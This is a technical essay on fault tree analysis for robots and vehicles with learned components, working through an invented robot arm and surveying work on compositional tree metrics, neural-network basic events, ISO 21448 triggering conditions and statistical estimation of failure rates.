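Someone still has to draw the part of the tree inside each component. In *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues generate the tree automatically from contracts. A contract pairs an assumption about the component's surroundings with a guarantee that the component gives as long as the assumption holds. For the policy, the assumption might be that the image is usable, and the guarantee might be that the arm stays out of occupied space. P is then a breach of the guarantee, and C is a breach of the assumption.

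Designers write a contract for the whole system and one for each component, and software checks that the components' contracts together ensure the system's contract. The software then searches for the smallest combinations of broken contracts that could violate the system's guarantee. Those combinations become the gates under the top event. If a component has parts with their own contracts, the software repeats the search one level down.

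Bozzano and colleagues tried this on an aircraft's wheel brakes, a standard example in aviation safety. The aircraft has a normal, an alternate and an emergency braking system. The software found that braking fails if all three systems fail, or if the emergency system fails while the power supply is lost. It inferred from the contracts that only the normal and alternate systems need that power. The resulting tree almost matched the one experts had drawn for the aviation industry's guidelines.

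Splitting the problem also saves time. Bozzano and colleagues compared their method with one that analyses the whole system at once, using the same solver for both. With nine possible faults, their method took 1.8 seconds and the other took 3.1. With 29 faults and 3,316 minimal cut sets, theirs still took 1.8 seconds, while the other took almost ten minutes.

The tree depends on how the designers word the contracts. In an earlier version of the wheel brake example, each half of the braking computer had a single contract to either pass on the pilot's command or declare itself invalid. A half that broke this contract could ignore the pilot while appearing to work, so in the generated tree, either half could disable the brakes by itself. Bozzano and colleagues put the command and the self-check into separate contracts, which removed these single points of failure from the tree.

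The tree includes every cut set that follows from the components' contracts, but even with sensible contracts it may also include false ones, because a subsystem's contract can guarantee less than its parts provide. For example, if the brakes happened to work without power, the tree would still show a loss of power as a cause of failure. The method gives cut sets but no probabilities, which Bozzano and colleagues leave to future work. *Model-based analysis support for dependable complex systems in CHESS* (2020) describes a design tool that includes this kind of analysis.

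### One tree with two answers

An installer who has joined the component trees into one Boolean function can calculate the probability with a decision diagram. But suppliers may not want to reveal their trees, and a function with thousands of events is awkward to share. A short summary of each component would be more convenient.

Bottom-up evaluation passes on one number per output. As in the arm's tree, that is not enough when two branches share an event.

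*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) uses the example of an attacker looking for the cheapest way into an office to explain the problem. The attacker has to pass a turnstile and then a locked door. Distracting the guard at the turnstile costs $30, and following an employee through the door costs $80. A forged badge costs $100 and opens both.

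A bottom-up calculation gives min(30, 100) = $30 for the turnstile and min(100, 80) = $80 for the door, a total of $110. But if a forged badge can be used twice, the attacker can get through both for $100. If each badge works only once, using badges for both costs $200, and the cheapest attack is $110. The tree is the same in both cases, so the answer depends on whether "forge a badge" is one action with two effects or an action that the attacker must repeat.

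In a fault tree, an event that feeds two gates happens once, so the analyst needs the reading in which the badge works twice. Passing on $30 for the turnstile and $80 for the door is not enough for that, because nothing in those two numbers shows that $100 buys both. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg pass on four numbers instead, one for each combination of results:

| Turnstile passed | Door passed | Lowest cost |
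|---|---|---|
| no | no | $0 |
| no | yes | $80 |
| yes | no | $30 |
| yes | yes | $100 |

The AND gate at the top requires the combination in the last row, so the answer is $100. With the four combinations labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, the summary is the list (0, 80, 30, 100). We can use that list to evaluate any gate further up without going back to the details of the tree.

### The algebra of tables

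Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg turn this idea into a general theory. A **channel** is anything that has a fixed number of inputs and outputs and can be connected to others of its kind. A piece of a fault tree is a channel, and so is a table that gives the probability of each combination of outputs for each combination of inputs. A **channel category** is a collection of channels with rules for connecting them.

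For tables of probabilities, the rules are ordinary matrix operations. Each column stands for a combination of inputs and each row for a combination of outputs. A component with inputs is therefore a conditional probability table in which every column adds up to 1.

- To join two components in sequence, so that the outputs of one become the inputs of the other, multiply their matrices. This adds up the probabilities of all the intermediate combinations that lead to the same result.
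- To place two components side by side, with no connection between them, take the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The tables (0.99, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.05) become (0.9405, 0.0495, 0.0095, 0.0005).
- To send one output to two places, use a copy operation, which turns 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. It gives the combinations 01 and 10 a probability of zero, because two copies of the same event can't disagree.

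Two other operations swap two wires and discard an output by adding up the rows that differ only in that output. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg use an existing theorem to show that every tree breaks down into gates, basic events and these wiring operations. Once an analyst has chosen a table for each gate and each basic event, the rules determine the table for every tree. Joining two pieces and then calculating their table gives the same result as calculating the two tables and then joining them. This is the compositionality that the installer needs, and mathematicians call a translation with this property a functor.

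The office example follows the same rules, except that taking the minimum replaces addition and adding costs replaces multiplication. Channels that pass single numbers instead of tables give the $110 answer, because copying duplicates the price of the badge and the attacker pays for each copy.

Earlier general theories had trouble with such cases. In a theory based on semirings, the analyst chooses one operation for AND and one for OR, but cannot choose how shared events are treated. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg counted at least three incompatible semiring theories for attack trees. For trees in which the order of the attacker's steps matters, the literature had four incompatible definitions of the shortest attack time.

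Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's earlier solution used **operads**, which describe how to compose functions that have several inputs and one output. A tree with *n* basic events becomes a function that turns *n* values into one, and replacing a basic event with a tree means substituting that tree's function for the corresponding input. Operads can describe almost every measure in the literature, however the measure treats sharing. But an analyst would have to specify a function for each of infinitely many trees, and pieces with only one output can't carry information about what two outputs have in common. Channel categories allow several outputs and need only a finite list of tables.

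Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg treat fault trees as a special case in which nature is the attacker. They prove that the tables give the exact probability of the top event if the basic events are independent. The copy operation handles an event that the analyst has named and drawn. When two networks make the same mistakes because they learned from similar images, there is no such event to copy.

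The theory does not cover, for example, one common definition of the average time an attacker needs to break in. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg have also not compared the speed of their calculation with that of decision diagrams. For robots, Gleirscher (2019) had already developed an algebra for combining risk factors in *Risk Structures*, but it is mainly qualitative.

### The arm's joint table

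To apply this to the invented arm, the installer needs a small table from each supplier:

| | Image usable | Image unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy moves the arm into occupied space | 0.01 | 1 |
| Monitor does not ask for a stop | 0.05 | 1 |

The camera's table is (0.999, 0.001), since glare occurs in one encounter in a thousand. Copying it gives (0.999, 0, 0, 0.001), because either both networks receive a usable image or neither does. With a usable image, the Kronecker product of the policy's and the monitor's tables is the list (0.9405, 0.0495, 0.0095, 0.0005) from above. With an unusable image, both networks fail, so the list is (0, 0, 0, 1). The joint table is the sum of these two lists, weighted by 0.999 and 0.001. The column beside it shows what the installer would get by treating the two failures as independent and multiplying their separate probabilities, 0.01099 and 0.05095.

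| Policy fails, monitor fails | Joint table | Separate probabilities multiplied | Probability of a strike in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00: neither | 0.93956 | 0.93862 | 0 |
| 01: monitor only | 0.04945 | 0.05039 | 0 |
| 10: policy only | 0.00949 | 0.01043 | 0.00001 |
| 11: both | 0.00150 | 0.00056 | 0.00101 |

The last column comes from the scanner and the brake. If only the policy fails, the monitor asks for a stop and a strike requires a broken brake. If both networks fail, a failure of either the scanner or the brake is enough. Multiplying each probability by the entry in the last column and adding the results gives

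0.00949 × 0.00001 + 0.00150 × 0.00101 = 1.61 in a million

for the joint table. The separate probabilities give 0.67 in a million, as the bottom-up calculation did. Most of the error is in the last row, where multiplying makes a double failure look almost three times as rare as it is.

Each separate probability is a sum of rows in the joint table. For example, adding the rows in which the policy fails gives 0.00949 + 0.00150 = 0.01099. If a supplier sends only this total, the installer can't recover the two joint probabilities from it.

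Neither supplier could have produced the joint table alone, because each knows only its own network. But each can supply its own row of the small table without revealing how its network works or what data trained it, and the installer can then produce the joint table. If glare becomes more common, the installer changes only the camera's table and needs nothing from the suppliers.

The drawback is the table's size, because each added output doubles the number of rows and each added input doubles the number of columns. Without inputs, three outputs need eight entries, ten need 1,024 and twenty need more than a million. A component with three inputs and two outputs needs 32. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg therefore recommend joining the pieces in an order that keeps the number of open connections small at every step, but they don't work out how to find the best order. Outputs that share no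 cause don't need a joint table, because it would be the product of their separate tables, so the arm's scanner can stay out of the table as long as glare doesn't affect it.

### Accepting a supplier's tree

*Model-Based Reliability and Safety* (2021) recommends component fault trees partly because using them requires teams to discuss failures wherever their components meet, which may reveal faults that a single large analysis would miss. It calls a reused component fault tree a good starting point for a new analysis, but Höfig and colleagues warn that changes made for a new product invalidate the old analysis. *Deriving Hierarchical Safety Contracts* suggests using contracts derived from the fault tree to record what each component depends on, so that engineers can trace which parts of the safety argument a change affects.

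Before joining a supplier's tree to the rest, an installer can go through the following checklist. The examples use the invented arm.

- Has the supplier named every outside condition that can make the component fail, such as glare, dust or a power cut, and given each one an input port? Suppose the scanner's supplier left out that the sunlight that blinds the camera also blinds the scanner one time in a hundred. The risk of a strike would then be 11.6 in a million, about seven times the calculated figure.
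- Do the probabilities refer to the same unit of exposure? The scanner's supplier might report 0.0001 failures per hour. If a failure stays hidden until a test every 20 hours, the scanner is out of order for about 0.001 of the time, which is the probability per encounter that the tree needs. An installer who entered 0.0001 directly would get 0.26 in a million instead of 1.61.
- Did the supplier measure under the conditions in which the robot will work? The policy's error rate of 0.01 might come from tests in which the worker reached across the arm in 20 percent of encounters, with an error rate of 0.03 in those and 0.005 in the others. If workers at this bench reach across half the time, the rate is 0.0175 and the risk is 2.06 in a million.
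- Do both sides of each connection mean the same failure? The monitor's supplier may count a stop signal as a success even if it arrives too late for the brake to prevent a strike. If late signals are as common as missing ones, the monitor's true miss rate is double the reported one.

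## Deciding which failures of a learned policy become basic events

The tree for the invented robot arm has one policy event, P, which occurs when the policy's own error moves the arm into occupied space. An analyst could instead define a separate event for each part of the network, each dangerous sequence of commands, or each situation in which the policy tends to err. The choice determines what testers have to count and which changes to the robot or its surroundings make the tree out of date.

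### One event for the whole policy

- **The arm moves into occupied space** (OR)
  - P, the policy's own error (0.01)
  - C, glare blinds the camera (0.001)

Testers can estimate P just by watching encounters and recording where the arm went. They don't need to know how the network works, so its supplier doesn't have to explain it.

The drawback is that 0.01 is an average over many situations. If the rate doubles next month, the tree won't show whether the cause is the workers' new gloves or the new lamps at the bench. Engineers who want to improve the policy can't tell from P where to start.

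An analyst could divide P by what the robot is doing at the time. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (Ghzouli, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) does this for an arm that hangs from a gantry and collects parts in an area it shares with workers. The paper diagrams the robot's actions, such as picking up an item and putting it down, and lists how each action could fail. When five practitioners from four companies tried the method, one difficulty was deciding how finely to divide the actions. This would be even harder with a learned policy, because its commands don't mark where reaching ends and grasping begins.

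### One event per internal block

In *HySAFE-AI* (2025), Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues at NVIDIA look inside the network instead. They study end-to-end driving models, in which a single large network turns camera images into a planned path. They observe that a traditional fault tree would show such a model as a single node.

Their reference architecture combines parts of two published driving models, GAIA-2 and GenAD. An encoder compresses the camera images into a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent representation. A denoiser starts from a noisy version of these numbers and removes the noise step by step to predict how the scene will develop. A decoder can turn the prediction back into video, and a small planning network outputs the car's path as a few points to drive through. Another block feeds in written commands.

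For each block, Pitale and colleagues list possible failures and match them to the guidewords that engineers already use to search for failures in ordinary software. A phantom pedestrian counts as an "incorrect value". A road edge that the network overlooks in unusual light can count as a "missing value", as can an e-scooter that it doesn't recognise because its training data are too old. Experts then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk score. These are five of the eight failures in the list:

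| Failure | Severity × occurrence × detection | Score after mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom obstacles caused by storing numbers at lower precision | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Wrong prediction of how other road users will move | 9 × 7 × 4 = 252 | 63 |
| Outdated training data | 9 × 6 × 4 = 216 | 54 |
| A planned path that is physically impossible | 10 × 5 × 3 = 150 | 50 |
| Corrupted training data | 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 | 40 |

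The mitigated design adds three components. A policy monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, a safety evaluator rejects paths that break rules or are physically impossible, and an arbitrator picks a path that has passed both checks. In the original tree, a single failure inside the network can cause an accident, whereas the mitigated tree also requires a check to fail.

The scores can't provide probabilities for either tree, because an occurrence score of 7 is an expert's rating, not a rate. The improvement in the scores is also a judgement. In every row, Pitale and colleagues leave the severity and occurrence scores unchanged and lower the detection score to 1, the best possible, even for measures that prevent failures rather than detect them. For example, training the network to tolerate lower precision should make it overlook road edges less often, but they lower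 the detection score from 3 to 1 and leave the occurrence score at 5.

For the invented arm, a tree of this kind might look like this:

- **P, the policy's own error** (OR)
  - The image encoder loses the hand
  - The action network turns a good encoding into a bad command

These events have no numbers because nobody knows how to divide the 0.01 between them. Testers can see that the arm went the wrong way, but they can't tell from the logs which block was responsible. The tree might still be useful in design reviews, where a list of possible failures inside the network helps engineers decide what to monitor.

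### Do neural networks fit into fault trees at all?

Pitale and colleagues make three general objections to using classical methods on neural networks. A defender of the single event P could answer each by saying that a tree only has to describe what the policy does, not how the network came to do it. This reply works better against some of the objections than others.

Fault trees need events that either happen or don't, but engineers can define such an event on a continuous quantity by setting a threshold. Brake pads, for example, wear down gradually and count as failed below a minimum thickness. The distance between the arm and the hand also varies continuously, and P occurs when it reaches zero. A network computes with continuous numbers and its failures are statistical deviations, but this is a serious problem only for events inside the network, such as "the encoder loses the hand", for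 which nobody has a comparable threshold. It is therefore a stronger objection to a tree of internal blocks than to the single event.

Pitale and colleagues also object that fault trees assume traceable causes, and that no clear causal chain runs through millions of interacting parameters. This is mostly not a problem for basic events, since a basic event is by definition where the analyst stops looking for causes. The analyst needs only a frequency for P. However, an explanation would help the analyst judge whether two events share a cause. Without knowing why the policy overlooks a black glove, nobody can rule out that the monitor overlooks it for the same reason.

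The remaining objection is that a network's behaviour changes with its surroundings and earlier inputs, whereas classical analysis assumes stable behaviour. To address this, the analyst has to state the conditions under which each probability holds, as well as describe the outputs. Someone observing only the dishwasher robot's outputs would simply have seen its breakage rate jump with the dinner parties.

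### One event per dangerous pattern of outputs

A network that controls a machine produces many outputs per second, and most single errors do no harm. If a car's detector misses a stopped vehicle in one camera frame, the car can brake slightly harder a moment later, but if it misses the vehicle in every frame, the car drives into it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) therefore uses the pattern of errors as the event in the fault tree. STEAM is a model of how sequences of errors lead to harm, and MoSAFE is a method for finding which sequences are dangerous.

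In Czarnecki and Kuwajima's main example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second has to stop 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. It can do this by braking gently from 112.5 metres before the stopping point. They calculate what happens if the braking cuts out temporarily. Interruptions that add up to less than 1.97 seconds never cause a collision, because the car can make up for them by braking harder. If they add up to more than 3.57 seconds, the collision could fall into the highest severity class. One long interruption at the worst moment is more dangerous than several short ones. A single interruption of 2.39 seconds can lead to the same 6-metre-per-second impact as two interruptions totalling 4 seconds.

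Small errors of degree can be harmless even if they persist. If the car always brakes at 86 percent of the required strength, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres.

MoSAFE works backwards from the car's behaviour to the network's errors:

1. *The car.* With time steps of a tenth of a second, a collision requires at least 19 steps without braking, out of the 150 that a normal stop takes.
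2. *The planner.* This conventional program brakes for obstacles that the tracker reports. Each step in which the tracker reports nothing is a step without braking, so the dangerous pattern in the tracker's output is also 19 missing steps.
3. *The tracker.* It remembers an obstacle for a few frames after the detector loses it, so 19 missed detections may lead to fewer than 19 missing steps. The exact pattern is hard to write down. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a wider one that is certain to include it: 19 or more missed detections, in any arrangement.
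4. *The detector.* This is a neural network, and its logic can't be worked through in the same way. The derivation stops here, and testers measure how often the pattern occurs.

At each step, the analyst looks for the widest set of inputs that leads to the dangerous output. Computer scientists call this set the weakest precondition. Widening the pattern in step 3 can make the estimated risk too high but not too low.

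Czarnecki and Kuwajima checked the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that the car could safely miss up to 16 consecutive frames. The simulated car had no collisions in 100 runs with 23 missed frames, collided in 17 percent of runs with 24, and collided in every run with 27. The model's limit was conservative because it assumed that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it isn't braking. They conclude that the risk can be limited by limiting the probability of 24 or more missed frames out of 56. However, the 100 runs are limited evidence that 23 is safe, because a true collision rate of 2 percent would still produce no collisions in 100 runs about 13 percent of the time.

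For the invented arm, P depends heavily on the pattern of errors. Suppose the policy issues 20 commands a second, 1 percent of them wrong, and the arm moves at 25 centimetres a second towards a hand 10 centimetres away. The arm then needs eight consecutive wrong commands to reach the hand if the hand stays still. If the errors are scattered at random, the chance that a given run of eight commands is entirely wrong is 0.01⁸, or one in ten thousand trillion. If the errors are concentrated so that the policy is wrong from start to finish in one encounter out of a hundred, P is 0.01. The error rate per command is the same in both cases, so the analyst can't determine P from it.

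A hand that moves towards the arm at the same speed halves the time available, which gives two patterns:

- **P, the policy's own error** (OR)
  - The hand stays still, and the policy steers towards it for at least eight commands in a row (0.007)
  - The hand approaches, and the policy fails to stop or retreat for at least four commands in a row (0.003)

Deriving such patterns requires a model of the machine for each kind of situation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima have modelled six driving situations but no sideways movements such as swerving. The backward steps also need conventional components whose logic an engineer can read. In a system made mostly of neural networks, the blocks pass each other latent numbers, and nobody can write down which patterns in them are dangerous. The arm's policy sends its commands straight to the motors, so the derivation would have only one step, from the strike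 to the commands.

Later work on driving has made little use of the idea. Pitale and colleagues include "temporal reasoning failure" in their list without saying how long an error has to last, and they don't cite STEAM. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) measures a perception system by its overall rate of missed objects. The automotive specification ISO/PAS 8800, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima expected to govern testing of the network itself, came out in December 2024. According to *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025), it describes how to build a safety argument but does not specify the safety requirements an AI system must meet.

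### One event per triggering condition

The vocabulary for the fourth approach comes from ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles. It covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough, a subject it calls the safety of the intended functionality. The older ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, the shortcoming is either in the specification, such as a braking level that designers set too low, or a **performance insufficiency**, such as an object detector that misses too many pedestrians. A **triggering condition** is the combination of circumstances that turns an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume in fog.

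This suits learned components, which nobody expects to be perfect. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says the standard "allows but manages" the limits of machine learning. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, explain that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Developers should then reduce the risk from the hazardous ones, including those still unknown.

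Marc Zeller of Siemens has built these ideas into component fault trees, the trees with input and output ports that Kaiser and colleagues introduced. A **component fault and deficiency tree** can contain ordinary failures, deficiencies, and measures that mitigate either. A deficiency is an insufficiency combined with the condition that triggers it. Zeller's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* describes a trial on a small rover that brakes for obstacles. The rover has ultrasonic distance sensors and a camera with a neural network that detects pedestrians. The minimal cut sets could combine a broken sensor with a deficiency in the network, and they showed where mitigation was missing.

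The rover's tree has no probabilities, because Zeller had no way to quantify a deficiency. He also found that it is sometimes better to model the insufficiency and its trigger as separate events. For the arm, separating them makes the arithmetic easy. The policy's supplier tested it with workers who reached across the arm in 20 percent of encounters:

- **P, the policy's own error** (OR)
  - AND
    - The worker reaches across the arm (0.2)
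    - The policy errs when this happens (0.03)
  - AND
    - The worker does not reach across the arm (0.8)
    - The policy errs anyway (0.005)

The branches contribute 0.006 and 0.004, which add up to 0.01. For a bench where workers reach across more or less often, the installer changes only 0.2 and 0.8. The policy needs no new tests as long as the two error rates stay the same. The tree also points to a remedy, such as moving the parts bin so that workers have less reason to reach across.

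The second branch covers errors that nobody has explained. Without it, the tree would contain only known triggering conditions and would assign zero probability to failures in all other situations. Zeller and Schnitzer ran into this difficulty with a driverless regional train. They based the safety case for its obstacle detector on a list of known concerns about AI. Unreliability in rare situations was one of the concerns they could not show was sufficiently mitigated, partly because developers would first have to find those situations.

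Triggering conditions also tend to occur together. ISO 21448 recommends an adapted form of fault tree analysis, along with STPA, a method for finding unsafe control actions. Gansch and colleagues drew such a tree for a car with two sensors and treated triggering conditions, such as dense traffic and hidden objects, as independent basic events. But dense traffic hides objects, and when they modelled this dependence, the effect of hidden objects on the risk rose by about 30 percent on Birnbaum's measure. Their data are constructed, so we can't infer much about real cars from the size of the increase, but dense traffic almost certainly hides objects on real roads too.

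Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that developers need to identify triggering conditions. The true trigger of a missed detection may be the background, or visual noise that nobody can describe. They suggest dividing the conditions of use into groups, such as by weather or vehicle type, and measuring how often the dangerous pattern occurs in each. The split by whether the worker reaches across the arm can be read as one such grouping. The analyst only needs to know that errors are six times as common when workers reach across, not whether the sleeve, the shadow or the angle of the arm causes them.

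A triggering condition that affects more than one component, such as glare, should have its own basic event. If the analyst had included glare in the policy's error rate, the tree would no longer show that the two failures share a cause.

### Should a software error have a probability?

All four approaches assume that a policy's errors should be included in a fault tree and given probabilities. This is controversial in aviation, where the traditional practice is to grade software by the harm it could cause and leave its errors out of the probability calculation, on the grounds that a given input produces the same error every time.

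A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft, could not agree whether a learned model has failure modes and failure rates. Opinions split as they had over ordinary software. While the committee was drafting the guidance, Pai (2023) asked other safety engineers for their views in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*. He noted that the European regulator, EASA, accepts both concepts for learned models, which he thought contradicted its position that software has neither.

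The usual reply is that the inputs are random even if the program is not. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue this for their detector, whose faults are systematic but whose input images vary with the weather, the appearance of objects and sensor noise. If a detector makes an error on every image of a black glove, the frequency of that error depends on how often black gloves appear. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and avionics manufacturers, stress in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a learned model's outputs are not random and that it responds consistently to similar inputs. This is compatible with the usual reply, which attributes the randomness to the surroundings.

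The reply shows that a failure probability exists for both learned and conventional software, but not that anyone can measure it. In practice, programmers fix the faults that testers find in a conventional program, so those that remain are mostly ones that testing did not reveal. By contrast, developers of a learned policy usually can't repair errors one by one, and a policy that errs in one encounter out of a hundred fails often enough for testers to estimate the rate. Engineers have already made such an estimate for an aircraft's sign-detection system. Testing could not realistically measure a rate of one error in a billion hours, either for a network or for conventional software.

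Leaving the networks out of the arm's tree would also mean assuming how often they fail. If the policy never erred, there would be 1.01 strikes per million encounters. If the analyst assumed that both networks always fail, only the scanner and the brake would be left to prevent strikes, and the risk would be 1,010 per million encounters. Even a rough estimate of P and M can be better than choosing between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

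Aviation regulators now seem willing to discuss failure rates but not to rely on them for critical functions. In its guidance, EASA asks developers to link a model's performance metrics to the safety assessment, and *AI Safety*, a paper on aircraft safety assessment, does so for a network that sorts inputs into two classes. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept machine learning in components at the two highest levels of criticality. The FAA has begun with less critical functions, such as using a small network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. In a report for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues use an autonomous runway-alignment system to show how a safety assessment can identify failure conditions inherent to machine learning. The committee's guidance was still a draft when SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication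 date of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists it among standards under development.

### Requirements for a usable basic event

An analyst can combine these approaches, for example by counting dangerous patterns separately for each group of conditions. However the failures are divided, someone must be able to tell from the robot's records whether a given event occurred. "The policy misunderstood the scene" fails this requirement, while "the arm entered the space that the hand occupied" meets it if the test bench can locate the hand independently. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that perception has a correct answer to compare with, such as the true distance to an obstacle, but planning does not, because several plans may be acceptable. Failure of a policy that goes directly from images to movement is therefore easier to define by where the arm ends up than by how far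 each command differs from an ideal one.

The event must also be countable, which requires a rule for what counts as one opportunity to fail. For the arm, each encounter is one opportunity, so if the arm makes three wrong movements during one encounter, P has occurred once. Counting camera frames instead would inflate the sample size, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and a thousand frames of the same glove provide little more information than one.

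A count is meaningful only with a record of the test conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes European guidance under which a learned component needs its own defined operating domain, in addition to the whole system's. The arm's policy would need at least a range of lighting, a list of permitted gloves, a top speed and the share of encounters in which workers reach across. It would also need the version of the weights, because a retrained policy may fail in ways the old one did not.

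Finally, no failure should count towards two events. Suppose every worker who reaches across the arm wears long gloves, and nobody else does. An analyst who enters "reaches across" and "wears long gloves" as separate triggering conditions would count the same 0.006 twice. P would appear to be 0.016, and the calculated risk of a strike would rise from 1.61 to nearly 2 in a million. Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoid such overlaps by dividing dangerous braking into three cases: the braking cuts out, the braking is too weak, or both happen. Each dangerous stop then belongs to exactly one case. Events that exclude each other are not independent, so the analyst should add their probabilities at an OR gate and never multiply them at an AND gate.

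For the arm, a definition of P that meets these requirements could be: "In one encounter under the stated conditions, with a usable camera image and this version of the weights, the policy's commands take the arm into space that the worker's hand occupies." If glare made the camera image unusable, the encounter counts towards C. If the policy commanded a stop but the arm kept moving, the motors or the brake failed, so the encounter does not count towards P.

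## Estimating how often a learned policy fails

For a policy whose weights no longer change, the probability of P, the policy's own error, is the share of situations in which the policy fails, with each situation weighted by how often it occurs. Pai (2025) defines a network's failure probability the same way in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

Software engineers call the frequencies of the situations an operational profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its estimates for image classifiers on such a profile because reliability depends on how people use the software. A supplier can therefore state P only for particular operating conditions. For the invented arm, P is 0.01 at the supplier's test bench but 0.0175 where workers reach across half the time.

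### Working down from a safety target

Pai instead starts with the failure rate that a system can tolerate. Its example system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches an area it must not enter. A camera films the scene ahead, a network checks each image for "No Entry" signs, and a simple rule determines whether a sign is there. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a missing warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in a thousand flight hours. A fault tree divides this allowance among the system's parts, and the sign detector is allowed to miss 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

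The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the detector has to work from 85 metres away. The pilot's three-second reaction and the braking take up most of that distance, leaving about 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images. Under the rule, the system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so the system misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.

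If the network misses the sign in 10 percent of images, and the images are independent, the probability of this is

Σ C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12−i), for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The sum is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the target. A miss rate of 12.4 percent would use up the whole target, so Pai sets the requirement at 10 percent per image.

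As Pai acknowledges, the images are not independent. Twelve images taken in little more than a second show the same sign in the same light. If whatever hides the sign in one image hides it in all of them, the system misses 10 percent of signs, about 2,000 times the calculated figure. If each sign were missed in either exactly seven images or none, the same miss rate per image would make the system miss 17 percent of signs.

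Much weaker dependence is enough to make the system exceed the target miss rate. Suppose one sign in a thousand is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, while misses are independent across images of all other signs. The network could still miss 10 percent of images overall, but the system would miss about 1 sign in 950, five times as many as the target allows.

Pai defends the independence assumption by arguing that it serves only to set the requirements, and that developers must later use realistic, correlated images to verify that the detector meets them. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, a detector that is always right, and the worst case, one that is always wrong. Any detector verified to meet the requirements should therefore also meet the target.

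This does not follow for the requirement on single images. A detector that misses one sign in ten, in all 12 images of it, meets the 10 percent requirement but misses signs at 500 times the target rate. The method is still usable because Pai's list of requirements also includes the target itself, 2 missed signs in 10,000. A developer who verifies that directly doesn't need to assume that misses are independent between images. The 10 percent requirement is then a goal for training the network, but the evidence for safety has to come from tests of complete approaches to a sign.

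Pai also calculates how many images a developer needs to check the rate per image. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the measured and the true rate, and δ is the highest acceptable probability of a larger gap. Pai sets ε at 0.012, half the distance between 10 and 12.4 percent, and δ at 0.001. These values require 26,393 independent images. Pai notes that this number is pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution. A normal approximation gives about 7,000 if the miss rate is close to 10 percent.

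These images must also be independent, so taking 12 images during each of 2,200 approaches would not be enough. Even 26,393 independent images would measure only the rate per image. About 15,000 complete approaches without a missed sign would support the actual target with 95 percent confidence, and about 35,000 would support it with 99.9 percent confidence.

### Working up from tests

Those last two numbers come from a bound for tests without failures. If the true failure probability is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this equals 5 percent, which is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the policy fails in at most 1 percent of trials. With one failure, the 3 in 3/n becomes 4.7, and with three failures it becomes 7.8.

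The calculated risk of the invented arm's top event is 1.61 in a million, so testing it this way would take about 1.9 million encounters without a harmful strike, or about 75 years at one bench running 25,000 encounters a year. Even then, an arm whose true risk was exactly 1.61 in a million would pass only one time in 20.

With a fault tree, testers can examine the basic events separately:

| Basic event | Probability to support | Trials needed without a failure |
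|---|---|---|
| P: the policy's own error | 0.01 | 300 |
| M: the monitor misses it | 0.05 | 60 |
| C: glare blinds the camera | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| S: the scanner fails | 0.001 | 3,000 |
| B: the brake fails | 0.00001 | 300,000 |

Nearly all of these trials are for the brake, and a test rig that applies it every ten seconds would finish in five weeks.

The saving comes from the AND gates. Showing directly that P, M and S occur together at most 0.5 times in a million would take 6 million encounters. Testing them one at a time takes 3,360 trials in total, and having 95 percent confidence that all three bounds hold at once takes only about 4,600. OR gates save nothing, because their output is at least as likely as any input. A tester who divides a limit of 0.01 equally between two inputs needs 600 trials for each, compared with 300 to test the output directly.

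Independence also matters most at an AND gate, and the 3,360 separate trials provide no evidence of it. Suppose a rare condition makes the policy, the monitor and the scanner all fail in one encounter in 100,000. The three would then fail together in 10.5 of every million encounters instead of 0.5. Each separate failure rate would rise by at most about 1 percent, far too little for testers to notice.

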